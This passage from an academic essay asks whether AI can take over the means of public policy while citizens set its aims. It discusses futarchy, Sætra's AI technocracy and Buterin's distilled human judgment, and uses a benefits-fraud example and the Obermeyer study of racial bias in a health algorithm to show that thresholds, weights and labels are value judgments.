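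*Overlapping understanding* works like a chain. The farmer can't follow the economist's models, but a party official with some training in statistics can follow part of them, and a journalist can follow much of what the official says. Each can notice when the next person along is bluffing. AI could strengthen the chain, because a system can explain a calculation as often as anyone asks and at whatever level they need. But the explanation only helps if it matches how the system reached its result, and someone must be able to check that it does. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue similarly that people can reasonably depend on a human expert in research because someone in the community understands the work and others can question her. If no human understands an AI's output, the community has no such person to question. They don't expect any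 individual to understand everything, as long as people understand it between them. A workable test for the benefits agency is whether its staff, auditors and outside specialists can together explain why the system selects the families it does.

*Competition* transfers to AI most easily. Experts who work for rival parties have good reason to look for evidence and arguments that their opponents ignored. An opposition party that can't afford fifty analysts might have its own AI system rerun the agency's figures overnight. It would need the agency's data, though, and a system that doesn't miss the same things the agency does. Two systems from one company, or two trained on similar material, may make the same mistake, and people could then take their agreement as confirmation.

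Careless or disloyal experts also face *sanctions*, such as public criticism, lost credibility or dismissal. These deter bad work and remove experts who do it anyway. An agency can remove an AI system, perhaps more easily than a civil servant, provided it still has people who can do the work. Deterring an AI system is harder because it has no career or reputation to lose. Heidari and Mohseni point out that people can still hold the developers to account. The penalty therefore has to fall on the developers or on the official who approved the system, and it will deter them only if investigators can trace the error to something they did or failed to do.

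### Reliability without grounds for confidence

In Christiano's original theory, these mechanisms only had to make the experts reliable. Prijić-Samaržija calls this position *reliability democracy*, a term she takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this view, a decision is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if citizens do not know why it is right. She thinks this requires citizens to trust blindly and to obey decisions that are not, in the relevant sense, their own.

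Prijić-Samaržija distinguishes two kinds of authority. Experts have *fundamental* authority when people simply defer to them, and *derivative* authority when people have their own reasons to think relying on the experts is more sensible than relying on themselves. She does not want everyone to master the experts' theories, which even other scientists often cannot do. People's reasons can instead be evidence about the experts' honesty, the reputation of their institutions, or whether Christiano's four mechanisms are in place. Suppose two towns use the same AI system to check benefit claims, and it pursues the public's aims equally well in both. In one town, independent auditors publish its error rate every month, while in the other nobody outside the agency knows anything about it. A reliability democrat of the original kind would see no difference between the towns. Prijić-Samaržija would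 say that only citizens of the first have a justified reason to rely on the system.

Christiano agreed with Prijić-Samaržija. He wrote that his earlier picture of democracy, in which citizens choose aims without knowing whether anyone pursues them, now seemed unattractive to him. He had resisted requiring citizens to be confident that their aims are pursued because he feared they would need some of the experts' knowledge. She persuaded him that the four mechanisms could also give citizens shortcuts to that confidence. If the science that a party relies on becomes seriously deficient, rival experts have an incentive to say so, and voters can notice the warning without understanding the science. Citizens must also be able to respond when their confidence turns out to be misplaced. Christiano later called the choice of aims "incomplete" without such confidence, and added that seeing what society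 has achieved helps people rethink their aims.

The second part of the fidelity premise comes from this revision, which makes the division of labor much more demanding. A lack of complaints is reassuring only if someone would have noticed a problem and had a reason to speak up. When an AI system sends wrong repayment letters, the first people to notice are the families who receive them, and they may have little time to complain and few people to complain to. Christiano acknowledges a general version of this difficulty. The economist Anthony Downs argued that the division of labor leaves some citizens, above all the affluent, far better informed than others, and that politicians pay more attention to citizens who follow what they do. Christiano's remedy is to give workers more voice in running their workplaces, which he expects to make them better informed about politics as well. More directly,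 a benefits agency could publish its error rates for each type of household, so that finding problems doesn't depend on who complains. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman and his colleagues think that confidence is not enough and that citizens must have access to the reasons behind public authorities' decisions.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Christiano relies on parties, universities and interest groups to discipline experts. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes using betting markets instead, so that "we would vote on values, but bet on beliefs". He argues that governments, including democratic ones, often adopt policies that hurt nearly everyone, even though some people knew better beforehand. He thinks putting those people in charge wouldn't solve the problem, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts.

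Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and manage its calculation after the fact. It might start from gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, and add health, leisure, inequality, happiness and the environment. Speculators would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect this measure. Under the basic rule, a proposal becomes law when a betting market "clearly estimates" that it would increase expected national welfare.

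The market has to produce two estimates for each proposal, one of welfare if it passes and one of welfare if it fails. Suppose the welfare measure *W* runs from 0 to 1. One asset pays *W* dollars if the proposal passes and nothing otherwise. Another pays one dollar if it passes and nothing otherwise. If traders care only about their expected winnings, and if interest is left aside, the second asset costs the probability that the proposal passes. The first costs that probability multiplied by the welfare they expect if it does. Dividing one price by the other therefore gives the estimate:

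expected *W* if the proposal passes = price of "*W* dollars if it passes" ÷ price of "one dollar if it passes"

At prices of 33 cents and 60 cents, the estimate is 0.55. A matching pair of assets pays out only if the proposal fails. If these cost 20 cents and 40 cents, the estimate is 0.50, so the prices imply that the proposal would raise welfare by 0.05. Hanson also describes a simpler version, the *called-off bet*, in which two people bet on future welfare and cancel the bet if the condition isn't met.

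Hanson argues that such prices can be trusted because a market pays anyone who can correct a mistake in them, while people who overrate their own knowledge lose money until they stop. He reports that racetrack odds predict better than racetrack experts, and that betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. These are good results, but they concern events that happen soon and need no definition. Futarchy, which Hanson himself calls "untried", would rely on bets on national welfare. These might take years to settle, and politicians would control the measure in the meantime.

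The prices can also mislead lawmakers because they show how well off traders expect the country to be if a policy passes, which may differ from what the policy would cause. Suppose an emergency relief program is likely to pass only if a recession begins. The recession would lower welfare in the cases where the program passes, so the market could make a helpful program look harmful.

Most decisions are also too small to change national welfare noticeably. For these, Hanson's longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, suggests general policies with narrower measures. People would bet on a rule for all stadiums, which might approve any stadium that markets expect to raise regional welfare or make a profit. A similar policy could cover a benefits agency's rules, with a measure such as money recovered minus the cost of recovery. But the market can choose the narrower measure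 as a means to national welfare, so voters might never consider whether it should include the days families lose looking for payslips. The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy because he doesn't think values and beliefs separate so easily.

### A decision box with human goals

Hanson leaves the choice of means to whoever is willing to bet. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) discusses leaving it to AI altogether. Sætra's argument has three premises. The first is that people should judge policies by their society's fundamental values, and that finding these values is the first purpose of politics. The second is that governments should adopt the policies that serve those values best. The third is that AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in certain complex areas. He doesn't claim that the third premise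 holds for current AI, and he says the paper is "null and void" until it does. To set the engineering aside, he imagines that a society has discovered a *magical decision box*. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it has outperformed human experts without any major error, but nobody understands how it works.

Sætra considers five objections to letting the box, or an AI like it, make policy.

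People may need to take part in politics to live well, as Aristotle thought. Sætra replies that most citizens take little part in policy-making now, and that AI could give them new ways to participate. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design the algorithm for a food donation service, which increased its efficiency and perceived fairness.

A government may also need participation to be legitimate. Sætra answers that citizens would be equally free to debate values and "equally deprived" of a role in forming policy, and that politics would be easier to follow once it dealt only with values. But equality alone is a weak defense, since the subjects of an absolute monarch are equally deprived too. Christiano offers a more useful standard. He prefers elected representatives to direct democracy, although they create some inequality, because they give even the least powerful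 citizens more control over their society. By that standard, an AI technocracy would have to give each citizen more power to get her aims carried out.

Some people think computers should not make decisions that affect human wellbeing, because computers lack morality. Sætra points out that this objection would rule out even brake assistance in cars, and he thinks the real concern is who takes responsibility. He would assign responsibility either to the companies that produce the AI or to a human council that supervises it.

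This leaves the objection that AI is not transparent. Sætra replies that politicians don't follow their economists' reasoning either, and that people can judge a policy by its results. I think this is his weakest reply. The imaginary society could test its box thoroughly before relying on it, but a real one would often wait years for results and would never see what another policy would have done. Sætra partly concedes the problem, writing that people know roughly how human leaders fail, but an AI might err in ways nobody could discover or correct.

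Sætra therefore makes it a precondition that humans keep control of society's values and direction through a democratic process, with control mechanisms and a backup in case the AI fails. He notes that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many machine learning models trained on normal behavior. Supervision also matters because companies build real systems for profit. Sætra has since put more emphasis on the risks. According to a University of Oslo page on his work, he thinks that democracy may need new and stronger defenses, and that people should resist careless talk of "democratic" AI.

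*AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), a conference address, stops far short of his technocracy. It borrows a principle from software design that separates mechanism (how something is done) from policy (what to do). It accepts cautious use of AI in the low-level mechanisms of government but argues that AI has no legitimate role in policy.

### AI as engine, humans as steering wheel

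In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. AI could analyze data and make predictions in futarchy's markets. He also described *distilled human judgment*, in which AI answers very many questions and human judges check a small subset, according to *Vitalik Buterin Proposes AI-Powered Governance With Human Oversight*.

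A benefits agency might use distilled judgment to choose an AI system. Several systems each decide which of 100,000 households to investigate. A panel of citizens studies 200 of these cases, drawn at random, and decides what the agency should have done in each. The agency then uses the system that agreed with the panel most often. Nobody has to write down a trade-off schedule, because the panel's answers imply one. People who can't say how many days of delay a recovered dollar is worth may still recognize an unfair investigation when they read about it.

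The method is weakest on rare cases. If one household in 1,000 has income from a seasonal job abroad, a random sample of 200 will miss every such household about 82% of the time. A system could then treat all of them badly and still match the panel perfectly. The agency could reduce this risk by deliberately sampling unusual cases, but someone has to decide which kinds to look for.

### What each proposal asks of citizens

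| Proposal | What citizens decide | What others decide | How citizens could notice failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Aims, trade-offs and constraints, definite enough to guide policy | Officials, parties and experts choose laws, rules and single decisions | Rival experts and organizations raise an alarm |
| Hanson | Who will define the measure of national welfare | Traders choose among proposed policies | Measured welfare falls short of the market's forecast |
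| Sætra | Fundamental values and the direction of society | AI forms and enacts policy | Results disappoint, or a control council objects |
| Buterin's distilled judgment | What the right answer is in a sample of cases | AI answers all the other questions | The AI's answers differ from the human judges' |

Sætra requires the least precision from citizens, so his AI would have to fill in the most detail. A society can agree that it values both security and fairness without knowing how many wrongful investigations it would accept. Sætra imagines an AI that fits its pandemic response to a society's tolerance for risk, but he doesn't explain how citizens would tell it what that tolerance is. Hanson's representatives have to be the most precise, since they must combine everything they value into one number. Such a number doesn't naturally include constraints, so the representatives would need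 to attach a penalty so large that no gain could outweigh it, or keep a veto outside the market.

Christiano wants more detail than a list of values and, unlike Hanson, keeps rights and constraints separate. But he gives no method for producing a trade-off schedule that an agency could apply. Buterin's method avoids this problem by letting people judge particular cases, which brings citizens back into the choice of means. Under the indifference premise, they have no need to take part in that choice.

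The proposals also differ in how they protect equal authority. Under futarchy, everyone has the same vote on the definition of welfare, but richer people can place larger bets on policy. Hanson can reply that a rich trader who pushes a price in the wrong direction will lose money to those who correct it. This protects voters' values only if the welfare measure includes everything they care about, because traders have no reason to consider anything else. Buterin's method would treat citizens equally in another sense if each had the same chance of serving on a panel.

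### An AI that could predict what citizens want

If AI can choose the means, it might also learn citizens' aims. In February 2026, Buterin proposed personal AI agents that learn from a user's past actions and vote on the user's behalf in decentralized autonomous organizations, online groups whose members make decisions by voting on a blockchain. A rival project reported the proposal in *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. It agreed with him that low turnout and concentrated power are problems, but wanted to return the vote to the person and protect it with cryptography. If such agents never made a mistake, a government could learn the result of any vote without holding it.

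In discussing who should set research priorities, Heidari and Mohseni argue that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They also argue that communities partly form their values by discussing them, so values are not fixed facts to be discovered. They would welcome AI that collects people's preferences and proposes an agenda, as long as people keep real authority to reject that agenda.

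A government would still have to let citizens vote even if a perfect system could foresee how discussion would change their minds, just as a surgeon who knows for certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. Christiano's theory supports the same conclusion, because he thinks the purpose of democracy is to distribute power equally among people who disagree. Citizens who receive exactly what they would have voted for have not exercised any power, and they could not have surprised the government by changing their minds at the last minute. Sætra's preconditions also rule out a substitute for the vote, since they require humans to set the values through a democratic process.

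Futarchy offers less protection. Hanson leaves values to elected representatives, but his manifesto doesn't claim that voting matters for any reason beyond showing what people want. If that were its only purpose, a perfect predictor of those wants could write the welfare measure. The government would still need a reason to believe the predictions remained accurate, and the most direct way to check them would be to keep holding votes.

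## Are weights, thresholds and objective functions value judgments?

The neutrality premise implies that turning a public instruction into numbers requires only facts. The benefits agency's instruction to reduce overpayments is a test case. Suppose the agency starts with fraud. A model gives each claimant a probability *p* that their claim is fraudulent, and the agency must decide whom to investigate.

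### The threshold rule

The agency can make two mistakes. It can investigate an honest person, who then spends days looking for payslips and may have to wait for money. Call the harm from this mistake *A*. It can also fail to investigate someone committing fraud, which loses public money and perhaps some public trust. Call that harm *B*, and assume for now that correct decisions do no harm.

If the agency checks a claimant, the chance that the person is honest is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. If it leaves the claimant alone, the expected cost is *pB*. Checking is at least as good as not checking when

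*pB* ≥ (1 − *p*)*A*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ *A* / (*A* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Investigators' wages can go into the same formula, where they raise *A* and lower *B*. The rule applies a general principle of rational choice, which is to take the action with the greater expected value. Jeffrey (1956) pointed out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that someone who uses this principle to choose between two actions needs only the ratios of certain differences in value. The agency therefore has to say how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but it doesn't have to price a sleepless night in dollars.

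Suppose there are 10,000 claimants. The model gives 500 of them a 0.9 probability of fraud, 1,000 a probability of 0.5, 2,000 a probability of 0.25, and 6,500 a probability of 0.05. Suppose these probabilities are accurate, so that a quarter of the people at 0.25 are committing fraud. There are then 1,775 frauds in all.

| Judgment about the two mistakes | Threshold | People checked | Honest people checked | Frauds missed |
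|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a fraud is four times as bad | 0.2 | 3,500 | 2,050 | 325 |
| Both are equally bad | 0.5 | 1,500 | 550 | 825 |
| Checking an honest person is four times as bad | 0.8 | 500 | 50 | 1,325 |

The aim and the model are the same in every row. An agency that moves from the top row to the bottom one spares 2,000 honest people an investigation and misses 1,000 more frauds. No further data about the claimants could show which row is right, because every row uses the same predictions about them. In Simon's terms for decisions, *p* is a factual premise and the ratio of *A* to *B* is a value premise.

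Choosing a threshold involves a value judgment, even when the threshold looks neutral. An agency with a threshold of *t* acts as if missing a fraud were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as investigating an honest person. A threshold of 0.5 therefore implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, which is a strong claim when investigating an honest person may leave a family without rent money. If the agency keeps the software's default of 0.1, it acts as if missing a fraud were nine times as bad, whether or not anyone there believes this.

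Limited staff can also determine the threshold. An agency with enough investigators for 500 checks will start with the most suspicious cases and stop when it runs out of people, even if nobody there has weighed investigating innocent people against missing fraud. But whoever set the budget fixed how many frauds would go unchecked, probably without realizing it.

Measuring *A* more carefully would help, but it requires more judgments. De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, offer public officials a method for weighing harm against benefit. The officials must decide whether a harm is anything that leaves a person worse off than she would otherwise have been, or only a direct loss such as losing her home. They must also decide what counts as a good life, since good moods, satisfaction and a sense of purpose don't always rise and fall together. A faster service may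 leave people more satisfied but give them less control.

Many philosophers also think that causing a harm is worse than failing to provide an equally large benefit, but this view doesn't specify how much worse. De Fine Licht and Folland settled this by adjusting a "weighting coefficient" until their principle gave consistent results across well-known philosophical examples. That is a reasonable way to make a moral judgment explicit, but it still depends on which verdicts about the examples people accept, and a legislature might accept different ones. They conclude that an agency should put avoiding wrongful loss of benefits ahead of marginal gains in efficiency. Here that would favor a higher threshold, at least where an investigation stops a family's payments.

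A better model makes the threshold less important. If every *p* were 0 or 1, every threshold between them would select the same people, and the agency would make no mistakes to weigh. Similarly, *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) argues that scientists gain little by considering the consequences of error when they have almost no chance of being wrong. So progress in AI could make the choice of threshold closer to value-neutral. But predictions of benefit fraud can improve only so far, because fraud depends on what a person intended when she filled in a form, and payroll records reveal little about that.

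### Weights

Some weights are matters of fact. If past cases show that an income gap predicts fraud much better than a late form does, a model that learns from those cases will give the gap more weight. As long as the records are sound, the designer has no moral question to answer about that weight.

Weights in the objective function set how much each outcome matters. Suppose an agency could either run payroll checks that recover $2 million a year but delay honest people's payments by 20,000 days in total, or introduce a simpler form that prevents $1.4 million in overpayments and causes 2,000 days of delay. Its objective function is the money saved minus the days of delay multiplied by a weight. If a day counts for $10, the payroll checks score $1.8 million and the simpler form $1.38 million. If a day counts for $50, the checks score $1 million and the form $1.3 million. The system recommends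 the form once a day counts for more than about $33.

Leaving delay out of the function is still a value judgment, since it amounts to giving delay a weight of zero. It can also make matters worse than before, because a caseworker who has no instructions about delay will usually try to limit it, while a system with a weight of zero will allow any amount of delay for one more dollar.

The system could instead report the switching point and leave the choice open. An official who learns that the answer depends on whether avoiding a day's delay is worth more than $33 knows what she has to decide, even if she has never looked inside the software. This works well with two options and one weight, but thirty weights and thousands of options would produce more switching points than anyone could consider.

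### A proxy for illness

American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra attention, such as more time with nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies a widely used one at a large academic hospital. Outsiders can rarely examine how such tools work, but the researchers had the inputs, the objective function and the scores, along with records of patients' later health.

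The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

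The software did not use race. The problem arose because its developers had it predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. It predicted these well, and Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. But Black patients had annual medical costs about $1,801 lower than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty getting to a doctor, lower trust in the health system, and the way some doctors perceive Black patients. Since people who needed care did not always receive it, accurate cost predictions understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients.

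The researchers also trained three models of their own that differed only in the outcome they predicted. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Each model also predicted the others' outcomes reasonably well. Yet the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-condition model. The high-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the total-cost model, but only 12.1% under the chronic-condition model. That loss matters much more to someone who wants the program to save money than to someone who wants it to reach sick people.

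Before the end of October 2019, New York regulators responded to the study by calling on UnitedHealth Group to stop using the software, made by its Optum business, or show that there was no problem. The company defended its product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the regulators' letter, in which they traced the problem to the software's reliance on "historic spending". That December, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to the agency that runs Medicare. Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias* reports that they proposed a federal investigation. The researchers had meanwhile shown that looking at more than future costs could reduce the bias,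 by 84% in one example, according to Government Technology.

A defender of neutrality can say that this was a factual error. The developers wanted to find the sickest patients but chose a bad measure, and better-informed people would have chosen a good one. This is partly right. Once a hospital has decided to treat illness, the finding that costs understate Black patients' illness is a factual one, and an AI system might have made it sooner than the researchers did.

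But Obermeyer and colleagues considered the manufacturer's choice reasonable, because reducing costs was at least part of the program's goal. Predicting costs was also the industry's convention. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. So when the developers picked costs rather than illness as the data to predict, they were partly choosing between two aims, saving money and helping sick people. Even a hospital that cares only about illness has to choose how to measure it. A count of chronic conditions gives priority to someone with five mild ones over someone with a single severe one, and medical facts alone don't settle which patient should come first.

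### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

Philosophers of science debated a similar problem in the 1950s. They agreed that scientists' values influence which topics they study, but many thought that this happened before the real scientific work began. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values also enter the work itself. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the scientists of the Manhattan Project had demanded, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.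 Philosophers now call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

The threshold rule is a numerical version of Rudner's argument. Jeffrey replied that the argument rests on a mistaken idea of the scientist's job. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine and finds it very probably free of live virus. That probability might be high enough to give the vaccine to a pet monkey but not to a child, so any single verdict on the batch will serve either the doctor or the veterinarian badly. The scientist should give both of them the same probability, and each should decide according to what is at stake.

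Jeffrey's arrangement suits the benefits agency because the same *p* can guide several actions with different thresholds. Asking for a payslip does an honest claimant little harm. If the agency thinks missing a fraud is ten times as bad as asking an honest person for one, it should send the request at any probability above about 0.09. If it thinks freezing an honest person's payments is four times as bad as missing a fraud, it should freeze them only above 0.8. A claimant at 0.25 would then be asked for a payslip but would keep her payments. The model supplies the probability, and elected representatives or people answerable to them can choose the two ratios. Whether citizens could set such ratios themselves is a separate question.

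Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and so has already made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept this hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. I think it is less serious for the agency than for science in general. An auditor can test the model's probabilities by investigating a random sample of the people it scored at 0.25 and counting how many committed fraud. Someone still has to decide how large the sample should be, but that judgment affects claimants far less than the threshold does.

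Jeffrey also conceded that his view did not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks list laws without probabilities. Software can attach a probability to every case, but people rarely want a bare number. A caseworker may see only a red, amber or green mark beside each name, and whoever decided where amber begins has set a threshold for her. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her argument concerns how advisers have to communicate their results.

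A more serious limit is that *p* is always the probability of some outcome, which someone has to define before a model can learn to predict it. Machine learning engineers call this outcome the model's *label*. Jeffrey's reply covers thresholds because the user of a probability can choose her own, but she can't change the label afterwards. No change to the cutoff would have fixed the hospital's software, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, and in the researchers' simulation the Black share rose at every cutoff above the 50th percentile.

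Douglas shows how early in the process such choices begin. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists classified the tumors on slides of the female rats' livers. Another expert classified the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a panel of seven did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations gave different results. The panel used new standards that were supposed to make classification clearer, but its members still disagreed and had to vote.

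Regulators relied heavily on this study, so a pathologist who counted every doubtful slide as harmless would make dioxin look safer than it is and expose the public to more of it. Counting them all as cancer would make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and burden industry unnecessarily. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses also caused liver damage that they could recognize on the slides. Douglas concludes that scientists take such risks long before anyone presents a probability to a public official, and that the official never gets a chance to consider them. In her view, values may influence how much evidence scientists ask for, but wanting a hypothesis to be true is never evidence for it.

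The benefits agency also has doubtful labels in its data. Its fraud model learns from old case files, and in some of them a parent reported new income a month late, which one investigator would have recorded as fraud and another as an honest mistake. Suppose 200 of the 500 frauds recorded among the 2,000 claimants with a probability of 0.25 are doubtful in this way. If the agency relabels them as mistakes, the group's probability falls to 300 out of 2,000, or 0.15. That is below the threshold of 0.2, so the agency investigates none of the 2,000. The relabeling changes who is investigated even though the claimants have done the same things, and even if the legislature has fixed the threshold by law.

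Jeffrey's approach can be extended to address part of this problem. The agency could report separate probabilities for clear fraud, doubtful cases and plain mistakes, as Obermeyer and colleagues reported results for several outcomes. Officials could then see how much the results depend on the label. But someone still has to draw up the list of labels, and officials won't see results for any that nobody thought to include.

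### From caseworkers to designers

Caseworkers used to make many of these judgments one family at a time. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis described how computers had changed this. In a *street-level* bureaucracy, officials meet people and judge their cases. In a *screen-level* bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but a program structures what they can enter and decide. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, software decides the cases, and the remaining staff mostly develop the system or answer questions from the public. Their Dutch examples of system-level bureaucracy included student grants and speeding fines. They argued that the discretion civil servants give up passes to the people who design the system and translate the law into code.

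The rule about "reasonable" installments shows how this happens. A caseworker works out a sum with each family. Software needs a formula, so a designer writes that families repay 10% of their monthly income. He may never have met a claimant and may think of the formula as a technical detail, but it now sets what counts as reasonable for everyone.

There is a good argument for putting these judgments into a formula. Caseworkers' judgments are scattered and hard to inspect, and some caseworkers are harsher to certain families than to others. A formula treats the same income the same way, and a legislator can read it and object to it. If she thinks 10% is too much, she can change one number instead of retraining hundreds of people. For a democracy, this could be a gain over the old arrangement, but only if someone tells her the number exists.

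Having a person make the final decision doesn't reliably return the discretion to her. At the hospital, doctors had access to the software's scores and made the final enrollment decisions. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrollment, so these figures don't isolate the doctors' judgment, but they do show that human review corrected little of the effect of the choice of label.

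### Values that nobody wrote down

An inspector can find the designer's 10% in the code, but a large language model, the kind of AI system that produces text, has no such line. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text and then adjust it to give the kinds of answers they prefer. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) argues that such models encode preferences about what counts as a good outcome or a reasonable action, and that these preferences come from training and corporate design decisions, not from users. The paper is a perspective with no new measurements, but it cites studies that found systematic political leanings and cultural viewpoints in widely used models. It also warns that people who take a model's answers for neutral information may adopt its values without noticing.

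Suppose the agency asks a language model to draft its repayment policy, and the draft sets installments at 15% of income. No one at the agency chose that balance between recovering money and protecting families. The company that developed the model probably didn't choose it, since its staff may never have thought about benefit debts. An official can still change the figure if she notices it, but she is less likely to notice that the model's summary of a family's file leaves out the sentence about a sick child.

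The agency could measure some of these hidden preferences. It could give the model a thousand invented case files with stronger and weaker evidence of fraud and record how probable fraud must be before the model recommends an investigation. If the threshold is about 0.3, the model acts as if missing a fraud were a little more than twice as bad as investigating an honest person. Nobody set this threshold, and it might change if the files described a different kind of family or the developer updated the model.

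If many agencies use the same model, its preferences will also affect many programs at once. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno discuss a related risk, that people who take advice from similar AI systems could come to make similar decisions that don't reflect the differences between them. They don't think this is inevitable, because it depends on factors such as how many companies supply the models and how similar the models' answers are. Human designers also have values that voters didn't choose, but fifty agencies with separate design teams would at least make some different mistakes.

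### When a value judgment becomes policy-making

An AI system does not necessarily make policy just because it embodies a value judgment. A clerk makes a value judgment when she decides that a smudged signature is good enough, or when she calls an anxious claimant before a calm one. If that made her a policy-maker, every government that employs clerks would be leaving policy to them, and the complaint that AI makes policy would not be a reason to object to AI in particular.

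Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, write that agencies increasingly use AI to "generate, interpret, and execute policy". These activities should be treated differently, because a system can exercise some judgment in executing a policy without generating one. I suggest that a value-laden choice is policy-making when it is *general*, *open* and *consequential*. A choice is general if it settles a whole class of cases in advance. It is open if people could reasonably disagree about it even if they accepted the aim and all the facts. It is consequential if it substantially affects who receives benefits or bears burdens.

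The clerk's decision about the signature is open but not general, and she can correct it tomorrow. A caseworker who sets one family's installments makes an open choice that matters a great deal to that family but binds no one else. The designer's 10% rule is open, general and consequential, as are the choice between a threshold of 0.2 and one of 0.8 and the decision to predict costs instead of illness. The choice between two statistical methods may be general and consequential without being open, if one predicts fraud more accurately.

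Even the choice of threshold doesn't always matter. In the example, nobody has a probability between 0.05 and 0.25, so thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 would lead to investigations of the same 3,500 people. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.26, however, would remove 2,000 people from the list. Before it uses a system, an agency can vary each setting across the range that reasonable people would defend and count the people whose treatment changes. Engineers can choose the settings that change almost nothing, but someone with political authority needs to decide the others. Deciding which range is reasonable also takes judgment, but it is a much smaller question for a legislature than the whole design of the system.

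Gulick's remark that the public experiences officials' many small decisions as policy suggests an objection to the condition of generality. If a hundred caseworkers each lean toward quick repayment, poor families face a policy of quick repayment, although nobody adopted one. I think this is correct, and it means governments had unchosen policies long before AI. But it doesn't make the individual caseworker a policy-maker, because she can't change the pattern alone, as a designer or an AI system that sets the formula can.

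The three conditions identify which choices are policy, but not who makes them. If a minister sees the table of thresholds and picks a row, she has made the policy and the system carries it out, however many cases it decides. If she signs a contract for the software without learning that other thresholds were possible, the designer has made the policy for her. Likewise, if an AI agent runs the whole program and revises its own threshold every month as new results come in, it makes policy every month, unless someone with the authority to do so has already decided how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

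## Do citizens have a claim over the means themselves?

A citizen may have at least four reasons to object to a method that works, and only some of them are easy to write into an instruction beforehand. Under the indifference premise, though, no citizen has a complaint about how an AI system recovered overpayments if a minister considered every plausible threshold and openly chose one, and the system stayed within every limit the legislature set. People often do feel this way. Few airline passengers who arrive safely and on time care which route the pilot took.

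### Four objections to a method that works

Some methods wrong people even when they succeed. An agency that suspects a claimant of hiding a job can announce an inspection and ask for her bank statements, or it can have someone secretly follow her for a month. Suppose both methods cost the same and find the truth equally often, and she never learns she was followed. The surveillance leaves her no poorer or more anxious than an open inspection would have, but she still has a complaint, because the agency watched her private life and gave her no chance to explain or object. Someone who judges methods only by results could answer that the problem is the risk of discovery, but then the wrong would shrink as the agency got better at hiding the surveillance, which seems backwards.

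Methods also differ in who bears the burden. A city that wants fewer cars downtown can charge drivers a daily tax, or it can ban each car on alternate days. Suppose both cut traffic by a fifth. Under the tax, people who can afford it keep driving and the rest take the bus. Under the ban, a surgeon and a cleaner can each drive in only every other day, although the surgeon can more easily afford a taxi. People who agree on the aim can reasonably disagree about which method is fairer. Support for an aim can also weaken among people who live near the projects that serve it. *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites research finding that about half of Germans accept onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accept one within 500 meters of their home.

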